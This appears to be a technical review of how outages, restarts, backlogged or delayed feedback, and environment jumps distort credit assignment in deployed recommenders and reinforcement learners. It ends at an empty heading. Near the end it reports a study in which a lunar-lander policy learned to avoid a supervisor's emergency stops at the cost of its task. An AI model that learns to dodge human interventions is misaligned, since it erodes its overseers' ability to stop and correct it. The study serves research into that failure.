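# Credit assignment across downtime, restarts, backlogs and environment jumps in deployed learning systems

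## Learning systems that are interrupted, and how credit goes wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It acts, records a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and adjusts its later behaviour to raise that score. Developers usually end training before they release the system, but some systems keep learning in service from their users' clicks, purchases or completed rides. The records these systems learn from also reflect server failures, late data and public holidays, which can change the reward for reasons unrelated to the program's choices. Credit assignment is the task of working out which past actions caused a reward. Misattribution is the error a learner makes when it credits or blames its own behaviour for a change that something else caused.

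*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the Decision Service, a learning system that chose which article to put in the most prominent slot on the homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site. Showing a particular article is an action. The reward is a click, which can be counted as 1, with no click counted as 0. The choice depends on a context, which includes the visitor's location and, for those who log in, age and reading history. A policy is a rule that turns a context into an action, such as showing politics to adults and sport to teenagers.

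In a contextual bandit, the simplest kind of problem with contexts, actions and rewards, each visit has one of each and is treated separately. The problem is hard because the site learns nothing about the articles it did not show. MSN therefore made a third of its choices uniformly at random, and the system logged each choice with its propensity, the probability with which the policy chose that action. Propensities let an analyst score a policy that never ran. The analyst takes the visits on which that policy would have shown the same article, divides each reward by its propensity, adds up the results and divides by the number of all visits. If an article had a one-in-ten chance of appearing, its reward counts ten times, which makes up for the nine visits in ten on which it did not appear.

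A bandit does not account for how a click affects later visits. If a site's goal is to bring readers back tomorrow, its learner needs a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state (say, a reader who has visited daily for a month). A discount factor between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9 a day, a click two days from now is worth 0.81 of a click today. Policy-gradient learners adjust the policy's parameters directly, making an article more likely to be shown in similar contexts in proportion to the reward that followed it.

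### Learning after deployment

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice train-then-fix. For example, AlphaGo's developers trained it before its match against the Go champion Lee Sedol and kept its policy fixed while it played. Behdin and colleagues argue that the best learner never stops learning if it still receives a reward signal after release and its world is too complicated for any policy it can reach to be optimal. They consider train-then-fix wasteful under those conditions.

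Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. It makes policy-gradient updates to maximize the expected reward of one suggestion in one context, so the problem has the shape of a contextual bandit. These updates need fresh data because they assume that the current policy produced the actions. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next one, so a two-hour outage can affect all the data behind an update. Behdin and colleagues report that Tab came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* reports that Composer, another Cursor model, gets a new checkpoint (a saved copy of its parameters) every five hours.

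The ride-hailing company Lyft uses a value function. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain it with a driver who logs on in Oakland at 7 am. If one such driver goes on to earn $300 and another $150, the value of being a driver in Oakland at 7 am is $225. After each match the system compares its old estimate with what the trip now promises, and moves the estimate part of the way:

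new V(origin) = V(origin) + α × [fare + γᵗ × V(destination) − V(origin)]

Here V is the value function, α is the step size, γ is the discount factor and t is the length of the trip. The matching algorithm then gives priority to trips with a large bracketed term, since those raise a driver's long-run earnings and not just the next fare. Lyft switched the new system on and off across its markets in 2021. Most measures took two to three hours to settle after the system came on, so each period had to last more than four hours. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13% and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated from internal models that the system added more than $30 million a year in revenue.

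How much of this comes from learning in service is less clear than Behdin and colleagues suggest. Lyft's control condition was its older, short-sighted matching, so the 13% combines the effects of planning ahead and of updating the plan in real time. A test at MSN offers a cleaner comparison. Agarwal and colleagues trained a policy on one day of data and tested it on the next two days without updating it. It earned 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on the second day, and 46% of that of a policy trained on the third. The test somewhat favours the newer policies, because each was tested on the same day it was trained on, but this is unlikely to explain a loss of about half in two days. The older policy probably did worse mainly because the news had changed.

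Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change that make a fixed policy decay:

- The system's own actions change the world it acts in. A Lyft match moves a driver across town, and a recommender can shift its users' tastes.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, in regular cycles such as seasons or in unpredictable shifts.
- The goals change, because the people in charge revise what they want or a regulator does it for them.
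- New situations turn up that no finite training could have covered, including very rare and very costly ones.

They rank the effect of the system's own actions as the main driver for Lyft, and the flow of unfamiliar code as the main driver for Cursor Tab. *Continual Recommender Systems* (Yoo, Kang and Tong, 2025) describes much the same pressure on recommenders, where interests, available items and popularity all shift continuously.

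A good learner should follow all of these changes, but it should often ignore an interruption, because the best article to show after a server failure is usually the one that was best before. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that the case for continual learning has a gap here. Their position holds only where the reward signal "exists and can be trusted", and they note that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. During an outage, the signal may well exist, but it may not be trustworthy.

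### Four discontinuities

A discontinuity is a break in normal operation that changes what a learner records. It can be downtime, a restart, a backlog or an environment jump, and a single incident in a data centre can cause several of these.

Downtime is a period in which the service, or the part of it that records outcomes, does not work. In January 2026 a storm knocked out power at an Oracle data centre that TikTok's US service relied on. For days afterwards users reported videos with zero views and a main feed that did not update, according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the zeros were "a display error caused by server timeouts" and that the real engagement data were safe. A recommender that trained on the displayed counts would have treated those videos as unwatched.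 Users also complained that their feeds, normally very personal, showed generic videos, but TikTok's statement did not directly address the algorithm, and these reports do not establish that it learned from the zeros.

In a restart, a process stops and begins again from whatever state it had saved. If the Decision Service's learner failed, it loaded the last saved model and replayed the events since then from queues that could go back seven days. Until the replay caught up, the site ran on an older model than it otherwise would have, and any events that had dropped out of the queue were lost. A restart can also cut a record short while the process it records is still going on. This is called truncation, and a learner will misestimate future reward if it confuses truncation with termination, a true ending after which no reward can come.

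A backlog consists of events or demand that pile up during an interruption and arrive together afterwards. On 12 November 2026, Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service for businesses, failed for nearly a day and left 450 million users without their inboxes (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*). Measurements by the network-analysis company Kentik show that traffic was about 85% below the expected level for nearly 18 hours, then about 19% above it some two hours after recovery began, as queued mail arrived (Rijo, 2026, *Microsoft's Outlook is back, and it brought 18 hours of mail*). Retried messages can take hours to days to clear, according to Fortune's *Microsoft’s Outlook outage didn’t end when it was fixed* (2026).

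Neither Microsoft's service nor its failure involved this kind of learner, but such a learner could easily depend on the service. For example, a system might test subject lines for a mailing list and count clicks by day. The subject line it tried on Thursday afternoon would appear to do very badly, and the one it tried on Friday could be credited with clicks on Thursday's mail.

An environment jump is an abrupt change in state or reward level that the learner's actions did not cause. Lyft's estimates of driver value in Miami started the week of New Year's Eve at about the previous week's level. They rose above it on the holiday, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, and returned to the earlier curve in the last two days of the week. Azagirre and colleagues present this as a correct reaction, and for matching it was, because an available driver in Miami was worth more that night. But if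 Lyft had introduced a new matching rule on 30 December and judged it against the week before, it would have credited the rule with an increase caused by the holiday.

### Unequal exposure

The basic error fits in one line of algebra. Suppose an interruption shifts the reward by an amount d on every visit it touches. Write q(A) for the share of article A's showings that meet an interruption, and q(B) for the same share of article B's. In the log, A's average reward is its true average plus d × q(A), and B's is its true average plus d × q(B). Subtract one from the other:

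measured difference = true difference + d × [q(A) − q(B)]

Suppose readers click on A 5.8% of the time and on B 5.0%, a true advantage for A of 0.008. An outage lowers the click rate of either article by 0.05, so d = −0.05. If 30% of A's showings fall within the outage and only 10% of B's do, the bias is −0.05 × (0.30 − 0.10) = −0.01. A's measured rate drops to 4.3% and B's to 4.5%, so A appears worse by 0.002. With these exposures, any true advantage for A below 0.01 changes sign. More data in the same proportions will not help, because it reduces random error but leaves the bias unchanged.

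*Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general version of this formula for online marketing tests. When the experimenter sets the traffic in advance but varies it from day to day, an option's expected running average is a weighted sum of its daily averages, where each day's weight is the share of the option's traffic that fell on that day. Adding the same d to every option's average on the outage days gives the formula above. Fiez and colleagues rightly call the assumption of a common shift a strong one, as discussed further below.

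In their own case study, the error arises without an outage. A marketer tests message A against message B with Thompson sampling, which gives each message traffic according to the current probability that it is the better one. After day 8, most of the traffic goes to A. On day 14, a statistical test finds no significant difference, and the daily figures show that B had the higher average on most days. A led overall because of when its traffic came. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, and the algorithm's allocation made it worse, since every shift of traffic towards A left less evidence about B.

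An outage can set off the same spiral. In the example of the two articles, each might have had 10,000 showings when the outage ends. The site now favours B and shows it 99,000 times a day, leaving 1,000 showings for A as exploration. A gains clean records so slowly that its measured rate takes nine days, on average, to overtake B's again. Without exploration, A would get no new showings and its measured rate would never recover.

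Actions can differ in their exposure to interruptions for ordinary reasons. One article may run mostly in the evening, when the servers are under most strain, or the policy may have happened to favour it in the hour before a power failure. The timing of the reward matters too, because a slow reward is more likely to be still outstanding when the interruption comes. If interruptions are regular enough, a learner may come to favour actions whose rewards arrive before the next interruption, which is called front-loading.

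When the outage affects the same share of each article's showings, the last term of the formula is zero. If that share is 20%, the measured rates become 4.8% and 4.0%. Both are wrong, and the difference between them is still 0.008.

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, prove a related result for learners that plan ahead. If the reward is the sum of two parts, one of which depends only on conditions that no action can affect, then the value function splits into the same two parts, and a policy that is best for the controllable part is best for the whole. The uncontrollable part ordinarily only adds noise, which means the learner needs more trials. Removing it lowers their bound on the number of trials unless the two parts move strongly in opposite directions. But the theorem compares actions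 under the same conditions, so its guarantee does not cover a learner that pools outage hours with normal hours and has no marker to tell them apart.

Experimenters can give each option the same mix of good and bad days by holding traffic shares constant. Fiez and colleagues' algorithm divides visitors equally among the options still in contention. Dividing rewards by propensities has a similar effect after the data are collected, because it estimates what each option would have earned with all of the traffic, including on bad days. However, the estimate becomes very noisy when a propensity is small. Lyft's random assignment of time blocks balances exposure only on average, so a single three-hour failure can still affect mostly one option.

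None of this fixes a comparison in which the interruption affects one action more than another. An outage that wipes out every click does little harm if both actions are equally exposed to it. A 20% outage cuts A to 4.64% and B to 4.0%, so the gap narrows but keeps its sign. The outage does more harm if A is a video that fails to load and B is plain text that still loads, because d then differs between them and equal exposure does not cancel that difference.

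The same limit applies to a policy-gradient learner. The probabilities of its actions sum to one, so a penalty that falls equally on all of them at a given moment doesn't change the average update, but it does make individual updates noisier. However, Cursor Tab can also show no suggestion. If a broken connection caused every suggestion to be recorded as refused but didn't change the score for showing nothing, the update would push the policy towards showing nothing.

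## Missing, late and backlogged feedback in recommenders

Most recommenders don't record when a user declines an item. They log the items shown and the clicks, and treat any shown item without a click as a refusal. If click logging fails while impressions are still being logged, items that users clicked enter the training data as refusals, and these false refusals can't be identified from any single record.

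### From impression to training example

An impression is one showing of one item to one user. The server gives each request a unique identifier and saves the features that the model used, such as the user's location. If the user clicks, the click carries the same identifier. A program called a joiner pairs the click with the saved features to make a training example.

The two halves of a training example, the features and the user's action, often arrive out of order. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou et al., 2022) describes a recommendation system at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that puts features in one queue and user actions in another, then matches them with a program called a joiner. Some users take days to buy what they saw, and the joiner cannot hold all the features in memory for that long, so it moves older ones to disk. When an action arrives, the joiner searches memory first and then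 the disk. At Google, a click could reach the data centre before the search query that led to it, because query logs are far larger and travel separately. *Photon* (Ananthanarayanan, Basker et al., 2013) describes a joiner that retries each click until its query arrives.

A recommender has to decide how long to wait for a click before treating it as missing. In the Decision Service, the system behind MSN's homepage, Agarwal and colleagues made the joiner hold every decision for a fixed period called the attribution window, which was ten minutes at MSN. If no click had arrived by then, the joiner released the decision with a default reward, such as 0. It held the decision for the full ten minutes even if the reader clicked after two seconds. Otherwise, the learner would have received quick successes while slower articles were still waiting for their clicks.

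A longer window catches more clicks, but the model learns from older data and the joiner has to store more impressions. *Sona Technical Report* (Udeneev, Krasilnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a music recommender with a minimum window of 15 minutes. A user's action takes a median of 45 minutes to affect the model that serves recommendations, and the window accounts for a third of that.

Choosing how long to wait for feedback is harder when the feedback is a purchase. In *MTL-MHOL*, Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026) used a month of data from the advertising company Criteo, in which a purchase could follow an advertisement by up to 30 days. Waiting the full 30 days would have left them almost no examples with a settled label, so they cut the limit to 12 days. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) describes a pipeline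 that predicts how long a user will watch a streamer over a window of several days. It waits for the full window, updating once a day on the examples whose window has just closed.

*Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) argues that daily updates are too slow for the shopping app Taobao, where the share of clicks that lead to a purchase falls sharply between midnight and 4 am. But short feedback windows favour items whose rewards arrive quickly, such as clickbait.

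### A stalled click stream

Suppose a site shows a million impressions a day, spread evenly, and users click on 2% of them. The click log fails for two hours while the site keeps working. In that time the site shows 83,333 impressions, and the joiner labels practically all of them as negatives. About 81,667 of these labels are correct, because those users did not click. The other 1,667 are what *Delayed Feedback Modeling with Influence Functions* (2025) calls fake negatives, meaning the user clicked but the record doesn't show it yet.

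Over the whole day, the recorded click rate falls only from 2% to 1.83%. The outage causes a much larger error in a learner that weights recent data heavily to track real changes quickly. If its estimate is a running average in which the weight of old data halves every hour, two hours of zeros take it from 2% to 0.5%. With a half-life of a day, it falls to 1.89%.

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) describes a failure in which the click stream goes stale while impressions keep arriving. The joiner, which matches clicks to impressions, then produces data with a click rate near zero, and the model learns to predict click probabilities near zero. These predictions lower the estimated value of showing an ad. If an advertiser pays $1 a click, an impression is worth 2 cents at a 2% click rate and half a cent at 0.5%. The system therefore shows fewer ads, which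 leaves it with less data to help it recover. The paper proposes automatically disconnecting the trainer from the joiner when the training data change abruptly.

This is a good remedy for a complete failure. The site in the example receives about 14 clicks a minute. If they arrive independently at a steady rate, a minute with none should happen by chance about once in two years, so an alarm could go off after one minute without clicks. With a ten-minute window, almost all the false labels would still be in the joiner's buffer and would never reach the trainer. Disconnecting the trainer for two hours does little harm by comparison, since even MSN's news policies went out of date over days, not hours.

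Partial failures are harder to catch. If the log loses one click in ten, the drop takes about an hour to stand out by three standard deviations, even at a constant click rate. Real click rates vary during the day, so the threshold has to be looser than three standard deviations. A tight threshold would also disconnect the trainer during a major news event, when fresh data matters most.

Recent descriptions of streaming recommenders barely cover this problem. Sona updates its served model every ten minutes. Udeneev and colleagues list the filters on its training data: fraud and bot filters, a minimum length of user history, and a block on traffic from test models. None of them checks whether feedback has stopped. The design may give some accidental protection, because Sona builds its training sessions from user events. A complete stall would probably leave the trainer with no data, which is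 much better than many false negatives. But one of its models learns to rank likes above plays and plays above skips. If likes stopped arriving while plays continued, the training data would show songs that users liked as only played.

*Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender that builds its examples from logged impressions and feedback, which probably leaves it more exposed to missing feedback. It typically serves a model trained on events less than an hour old, so a two-hour outage in click data could affect users' recommendations before it ended.

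General work on machine learning in production offers some tools. The Decision Service could roll back a policy that did much worse than the previous best policy would have done. That comparison would miss a stalled click stream, because the estimated reward of every policy would fall to zero. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes restoring the old model after data corruption and then forbidding retraining for a time, with no override. The ban seems right for an outage, since retraining on the same records would bring the error back. But the corruption must first be detected, and two of the proposed checks would struggle to detect a click outage. One looks for unusual jumps in the input features, which a click outage doesn't change. Another rejects a new model that does worse than always guessing the most common label, but a model that predicts no clicks would get a perfect score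 if the test data came from the broken click stream.

Missing feedback can also make an item look better than it is. Luo and colleagues study purchases that the buyer keeps, so their system waits for refunds as well as sales. Their dataset has 3.7 million purchases and 2 million refunds. The share of refunds is high because they deliberately oversampled active users who often return goods. If the refund log failed, the recorded number of kept purchases would more than double for the affected sales. The error would most favor items that buyers often return.

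### When the late clicks arrive

Every click has an event time, when the user clicked, and an arrival time, when the joiner received it. Suppose a user sees an article at 14:25 and clicks at 14:30, but the click reaches the joiner at 16:05. The user clicked after five minutes, within a ten-minute window, but a joiner that uses arrival time will measure a delay of 100 minutes and reject the click. Such a system loses almost the entire backlog, even if every click was stored.

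*Providing Streaming Joins as a Service at Facebook* (Jacques-Silva, Lei and colleagues, 2018) describes a joiner that uses event time. Phones may upload their logs hours late, and the engineers found that a fixed window fails when an upstream system has a backlog. The joiner estimates each stream's progress from a low percentile of its recent event times and pauses whichever stream is too far ahead. With a three-minute window, it processes impressions from 14:00 only once the click stream has reached about 14:03. If all clicks stall, the impressions wait too, so the joiner releases almost no false negatives.

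This seems a better defence than an alarm, because it needs no threshold for an abnormal click rate. It can still fail when clicks stop arriving from just one region, because clicks from elsewhere move the estimate forward and the joiner stops waiting for the delayed ones. It also cannot recover a click that no server stored. Event times can be wrong too. Tejera Vicente and colleagues found a few purchases that apparently happened before the visit that led to them, probably because of logging errors.

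If the joiner has already released the false negatives, the operator can drop the 1,667 late clicks, add them as new positive examples beside the old negatives, or use them to relabel the original examples. The last row of the table shows what happens if the system adds the clicks and then accidentally processes them again.

| Treatment of the late clicks | Examples | Positives | Click rate in the outage | Click rate over the day |
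|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1,000,000 | 18,333 | 0% | 1.83% |
| Add them as extra positives | 1,001,667 | 20,000 | 1.96% | 1.997% |
| Relabel the originals | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 2% |
| Add them twice | 1,003,333 | 21,667 | 3.85% | 2.16% |

Dropping the clicks makes the error permanent. It does the most harm to the items the site happened to show during those two hours, as in the earlier example of the two articles.

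Adding them looks nearly harmless in the table's daily totals, but a streaming learner doesn't train on daily totals. Suppose the whole backlog arrives within ten minutes of recovery. The site would normally produce 6,944 examples with 139 clicks in that time, but with the backlog it produces 8,611 examples with 1,806 clicks, an apparent click rate of 21%. A fast learner that has just trained for two hours on examples without clicks now trains on data in which about one example in five is a click. The joiner has attached each click to the right article, so the relative order of articles may be unaffected, but any part of the model that tracks the overall click rate will overshoot.

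Relabelling corrects the data but does not undo the updates the model has already made from the false labels. To undo those, the operator must restore the parameters from before the outage and train again on the corrected records. Stored copies of the data must be corrected too. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one stream feeds live training and also goes into a data warehouse every hour, where engineers use it to warm up new models. If the warehouse tables are left uncorrected, a model trained on them months later can learn from the same false labels.

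Duplicates are common after a failure. Many queues guarantee that each message is delivered at least once, so a program that crashes may receive some messages again when it restarts. Sona's trainer reads from a queue of this type. In the example, a second delivery of the backlog would almost double the apparent click rate for the outage hours. Duplicates don't affect relabelling, because changing a label to positive twice has the same effect as changing it once.

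Photon had to prevent duplicates because Google billed advertisers from its output. It keeps a registry of every click it has joined in the last N days, with copies in several data centres, and writes a joined click only after adding the click's identifier to the registry. It discards any click that arrives more than N days late, because it can no longer check whether it has already joined that click. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues report that some data-centre interruptions last days or weeks, so anyone using this design for a learner would need to choose N with the longest plausible outage in mind.

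### Corrections for late labels

Clicks and purchases arrive late even when every server works, and researchers have developed several corrections for this. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes a pipeline by Ktena and colleagues that labels every example negative at once and adds a positive copy if the user later converts, which means buying or doing whatever else the system counts as success. If the true conversion rate is p, each original example produces p extra positives on average, so the recorded rate r is

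r = p / (1 + p)

When the true rate p is 2%, the recorded rate r is 1.96%, as in the table. When p is 30%, r is only 23%. Solving for p gives p = r / (1 − r), which can be used to correct the model's output after training.

A later method, ES-DFM, waits for a short observation window before it assigns a negative label. Let d be the share of true conversions that come after this window. For each original example, the training stream contains p positives, on time or late, and 1 − p + pd negatives, since the late conversions first appear as negatives. The total is 1 + pd. Luo and colleagues derive the weights by dividing the true share of each label by its recorded share:

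weight of a positive = 1 + pd

weight of a negative = (1 − p)(1 + pd) / (1 − p + pd)

Both p and d depend on the features of the example. The current model supplies p, and a second model, trained on historical logs, supplies d. In the experiments, the observation window is 15 minutes, and the system accepts conversions for three days. If p is 2% and d is 10%, the weights are 1.002 and 0.99996, which have little effect because most of the correction comes from the late positives when they arrive.

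*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) proposes a method known as FSIW, which does not wait for the missing positives and gives more weight to those already recorded:

weight of a recorded positive = 1 / P(recorded by now | true conversion)

weight of a recorded negative = P(no conversion ever | none recorded by now)

Suppose 1,000 clicks will lead to 20 purchases, of which 16 have been recorded. Each recorded purchase gets a weight of 20/16 = 1.25. Of the 984 recorded negatives, 980 are real, so each gets a weight of 980/984. The weighted totals are then 20 and 980, which match the true counts. The weights depend on the probability that a purchase has been recorded and the probability that a recorded negative is real. The method estimates both from old logs by picking a past date and checking which conversions were still missing on that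 date. This assumes that the old logs are now complete.

The earliest of these corrections, which Olivier Chapelle published in 2014, assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution. The probability of still seeing no conversion after a time t is then

P(none recorded after t) = (1 − p) + p × exp(−λt)

where 1/λ is the average delay. The first term covers people who will never convert, and the second covers those who have not converted yet. This can be a poor fit even in normal operation. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction* (2020) reports that a model with a more flexible delay distribution, which also used the sequence of user behaviour, beat Chapelle's by 0.82% on public data and 3.16% on a company's own data.

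Tejera Vicente and colleagues avoid labelling an example before the answer is known. They divide the waiting time into periods, for example 0 to 5 minutes, 5 to 10, 10 to 20, and 20 minutes to about 22 hours. For each period b, the model estimates h(b), the probability of a conversion in that period if none came earlier. The overall probability of a conversion is then

p = 1 − (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(B))

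where B is the number of periods. A negative label counts for a period only after the period has fully elapsed, so the model can learn about the first five minutes almost immediately without guessing about the rest of the day. The method matched FSIW's accuracy in their tests.

### When an outage causes the delay

All of these methods learn how long users normally take to respond, but an outage has little to do with user behavior. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that such corrections often assume the same delay pattern in training and in use. A sales promotion can make this assumption less accurate, and an outage makes it false because the chance of receiving a click drops to zero for all users at once.

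Under Chapelle's formula, if the average delay is five minutes, the chance that a real click is still outstanding after two hours is exp(−24), or about 4 in 100 billion. The model would wrongly treat two hours of silence as near-certain proof that the user did not click. The period-by-period method makes a similar mistake if it uses an ordinary clock to decide when a period has elapsed. A simple fix is to count the period as elapsed only once the click stream has progressed past the period's end, as in Facebook's joiner.

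FSIW fails for a different reason. During the outage the probability that a true click has been recorded is zero, so the weight would be one divided by zero, and there are no recorded positives to apply it to. An operator who knows about the outage could spread the correction over the whole day. Eleven-twelfths of the day's clicks were recorded, so each would get a weight of 12/11, which brings the 18,333 recorded clicks back to the true total of 20,000. But this assumes the lost clicks resembled the others. *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023) warns that recent fake negatives may differ from the positives already on record, even without an outage. If the log failed while the site was showing a football final, the operator couldn't tell from the rest of the day's clicks how many people wanted to read about it.

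ES-DFM needs a steady mixture of fresh negatives and late positives. In an outage, it receives two hours of negatives and then a burst of positives. A model trained only on negatives moves its predictions towards zero, whatever weight above zero the negatives have. Setting d to 1 for the affected examples would make the weights correct over the two periods combined, but a streaming learner updates during the first period, before the positives arrive.

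A variant called DEFER also adds a second copy of each negative once the system considers it confirmed. If the backlogged clicks arrive before then, they prevent the system from confirming fake negatives. If they arrive later or never, the learner trains on each fake negative twice. A three-day attribution window therefore protects against a two-hour outage much better than a ten-minute window does.

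An outage can also destroy the information carried by the delay between a click and a purchase. Luo and colleagues found that Taobao users who buy often also buy sooner after clicking, and their method uses the delay as a sign of the user's interest. If it measured the delay by when the purchase record arrived, it would underestimate the interest of every customer whose purchase was held in a backlog.

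### Returning customers

The late clicks in these examples record what users did during the outage. A different kind of backlog forms when the shop itself is down and people postpone their purchases until it recovers. The event times of these purchases are correct. Even if the joiner matches every purchase to the right impression, with no duplicates, the learner may still credit the wrong policy.

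A hypothetical shop gets 83,333 visits in a typical two-hour period, and 2% of them lead to a purchase. It closes for two hours and turns away 1,667 buyers. Half of them come back in the next two hours, and each buys something on a single visit. In those two hours, the shop records 2,500 purchases from 84,167 visits, a rate of 2.97%. If the operator used the restart to install a new policy, the policy appears to have raised sales per visit by almost half. In the formula for unequal exposure, d is now positive and affects only the policy that was live at recovery.

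The error can also go the other way. *Habits and demand changes after COVID-19* (2021) models how demand for a reopened sector can end up higher or lower than before the lockdown. People who found a good substitute, or lost the habit, may not return. *Modeling Trust and Liquidity Under Payment System Stress* (2026) simulates a payment service that fails and recovers. Customer avoidance peaks after the worst of the outage and fades slowly, and withdrawals of money peak during the recovery. A policy installed during the recovery would be wrongly blamed for the loss of customers whom the failure had driven away.

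No one seems to have published a field measurement of how much credit or blame a recommender has assigned to its policy after an outage, so the 2.97% is only an illustration. The effect probably varies a great deal between products, because someone who needs a train ticket will try again in an hour, while someone who wanted to watch a short video has probably found another one.

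## Pauses, resets and environment jumps in value learning

An interruption can distort a learner's value function even if every reward in its log is correct. The learner's software evaluates an action partly by rewards that have not arrived yet, so it has to assign a value to what comes after the interruption. If the record of a Lyft trip stops midway, for example, the software has no destination value, and whatever it uses instead affects its estimate for the starting point.

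### The one-step update

For a process that moves in single steps, Lyft's update becomes

δ = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = V(s) + α × δ

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the action, r is the reward, and α and γ are again the step size and the discount factor. The sum r + γ × V(s′) is the target. The temporal-difference error, δ, is the target minus the old estimate. Many learners also use δ to adjust the policy, making the last action more likely when δ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

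Bootstrapping means using V(s′) in place of rewards not yet seen. It lets the learner update after every step, but any error in V(s′) counts for or against the last action.

Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 every minute, with a discount factor of 0.99 per minute. The value of its state is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which comes to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. In normal operation the error is 1 + 99 − 100 = 0. Then a technician pauses the machine and restarts it in a different state, worth 40. The software can record this cut in three ways:

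| Record of the cut | Value used for the next state | Target | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | 1 | −99 |
| Truncation | 100, from the state just before the cut | 100 | 0 |
| Ordinary step into the post-reset state | 40 | 40.6 | −59.4 |

Treating the pause as truncation gives the right answer, because the machine was doing as well as ever when the technician stopped it. Treating it as termination produces an error of −99, which the learner attributes to the last action. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for that state drops from 100 to 90.1. The next time the machine passes through the preceding state, the error there is 1 + 0.99 × 90.1 − 100 = −9.8, so the underestimate spreads to states in which nobody ever paused the machine.

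The error from the ordinary step is harder to catch because it depends on the state in which the machine restarts. A restart in a state worth 150 would give the last action 49.5 of undeserved credit, while a restart in a state worth 100 would leave no error to detect.

A false ending changes the error by −γ × V(s′), regardless of the pause's length. This change is positive when V(s′) is negative. If the machine receives a penalty of 1 every minute, its value is −100 and a false ending gives an error of +99. The learner then credits the last action with an escape from future penalties. If pauses occur at random, on average once every 100 minutes, and the software records each as an ending, the estimated value of the original machine settles at 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. A discount factor of 0.98 would give the same value, so recording pauses as endings also makes the learner favour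 early rewards.

Programmers also make the opposite mistake of bootstrapping across true endings, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as the most common one-line bug in computing returns. If the machine destroys itself and the software still adds a future value of 99 to the target, the error is zero and the fatal action gets no blame. The textbook suggests testing whether the target equals the immediate reward at every recorded ending. This test would miss a pause wrongly labelled as an ending, because it checks the arithmetic and not the label.

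### Evidence from time limits

Most of the evidence on false endings comes from time limits, because researchers routinely stop a simulation after a fixed number of steps and restart it. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes tasks that really end at the limit from tasks where the limit is only a convenience for training.

Their simplest experiment uses a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and every attempt stops after at most three steps. A standard learner, which treated the time limit as an ending and could not see the clock, always headed for the nearer goal, even with too little time to reach it. A learner that bootstrapped at the limit learned from these short attempts to head for the 50 from every cell, which is the best policy without a time limit.

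They then trained simulated robots with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. For a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, training attempts lasted at most 300 steps and tests lasted up to a million. Bootstrapping at the limit clearly beat the standard method on both. A hopper trained on attempts of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

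False endings may do more damage when a learner uses experience replay, which means storing old experience and reusing it. Where the time-outs fall depends on the policy at the time, so stored endings go out of date as the policy changes. On a larger grid, the standard learner got worse quickly as its store grew, but the size of the store made almost no difference to a learner that bootstrapped at the time limit. A deployed learner with replay would face a similar problem after a mislabelled outage, because it would repeat the error each time it drew that record.

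Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found the same benefit with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator, also using ten seeds. The gains were largest for the four-legged robot Ant and the running robot HalfCheetah, which reached the 1,000-step limit more readily than robots that tended to fall first. This supports the explanation, because a learner that rarely reaches the limit has few false endings to correct.

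Pardo and colleagues write that the method is valid for any early stop that does not come from the environment itself. That would include a server failure, but bootstrapping still needs a reliable value estimate for the last state. If the learner has hardly visited that state, the estimate may be wrong. Bootstrapping is usually still better than treating the failure as a true termination, which is certain to introduce an error.

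Emergency stops are closer to what happens in deployment. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) fine-tuned a policy for a simulated lunar lander while a supervisor stopped the lander whenever it behaved badly. In one test they set the reward for every stop to zero, so the policy should have stayed as it was. But they recorded the stops as terminations, and the policy learned to avoid them even though this meant it no longer landed. To remedy this, they recorded stops as truncations. If e is 1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, this changes the target from −e to −e + γ × V(s′), which leaves only the penalty the designer chose.

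These stops depended on the lander's actions, so it could learn to avoid them. A power failure that happens regardless of the action would lead to avoidance much less consistently, though it would still distort the values.

### Current practice

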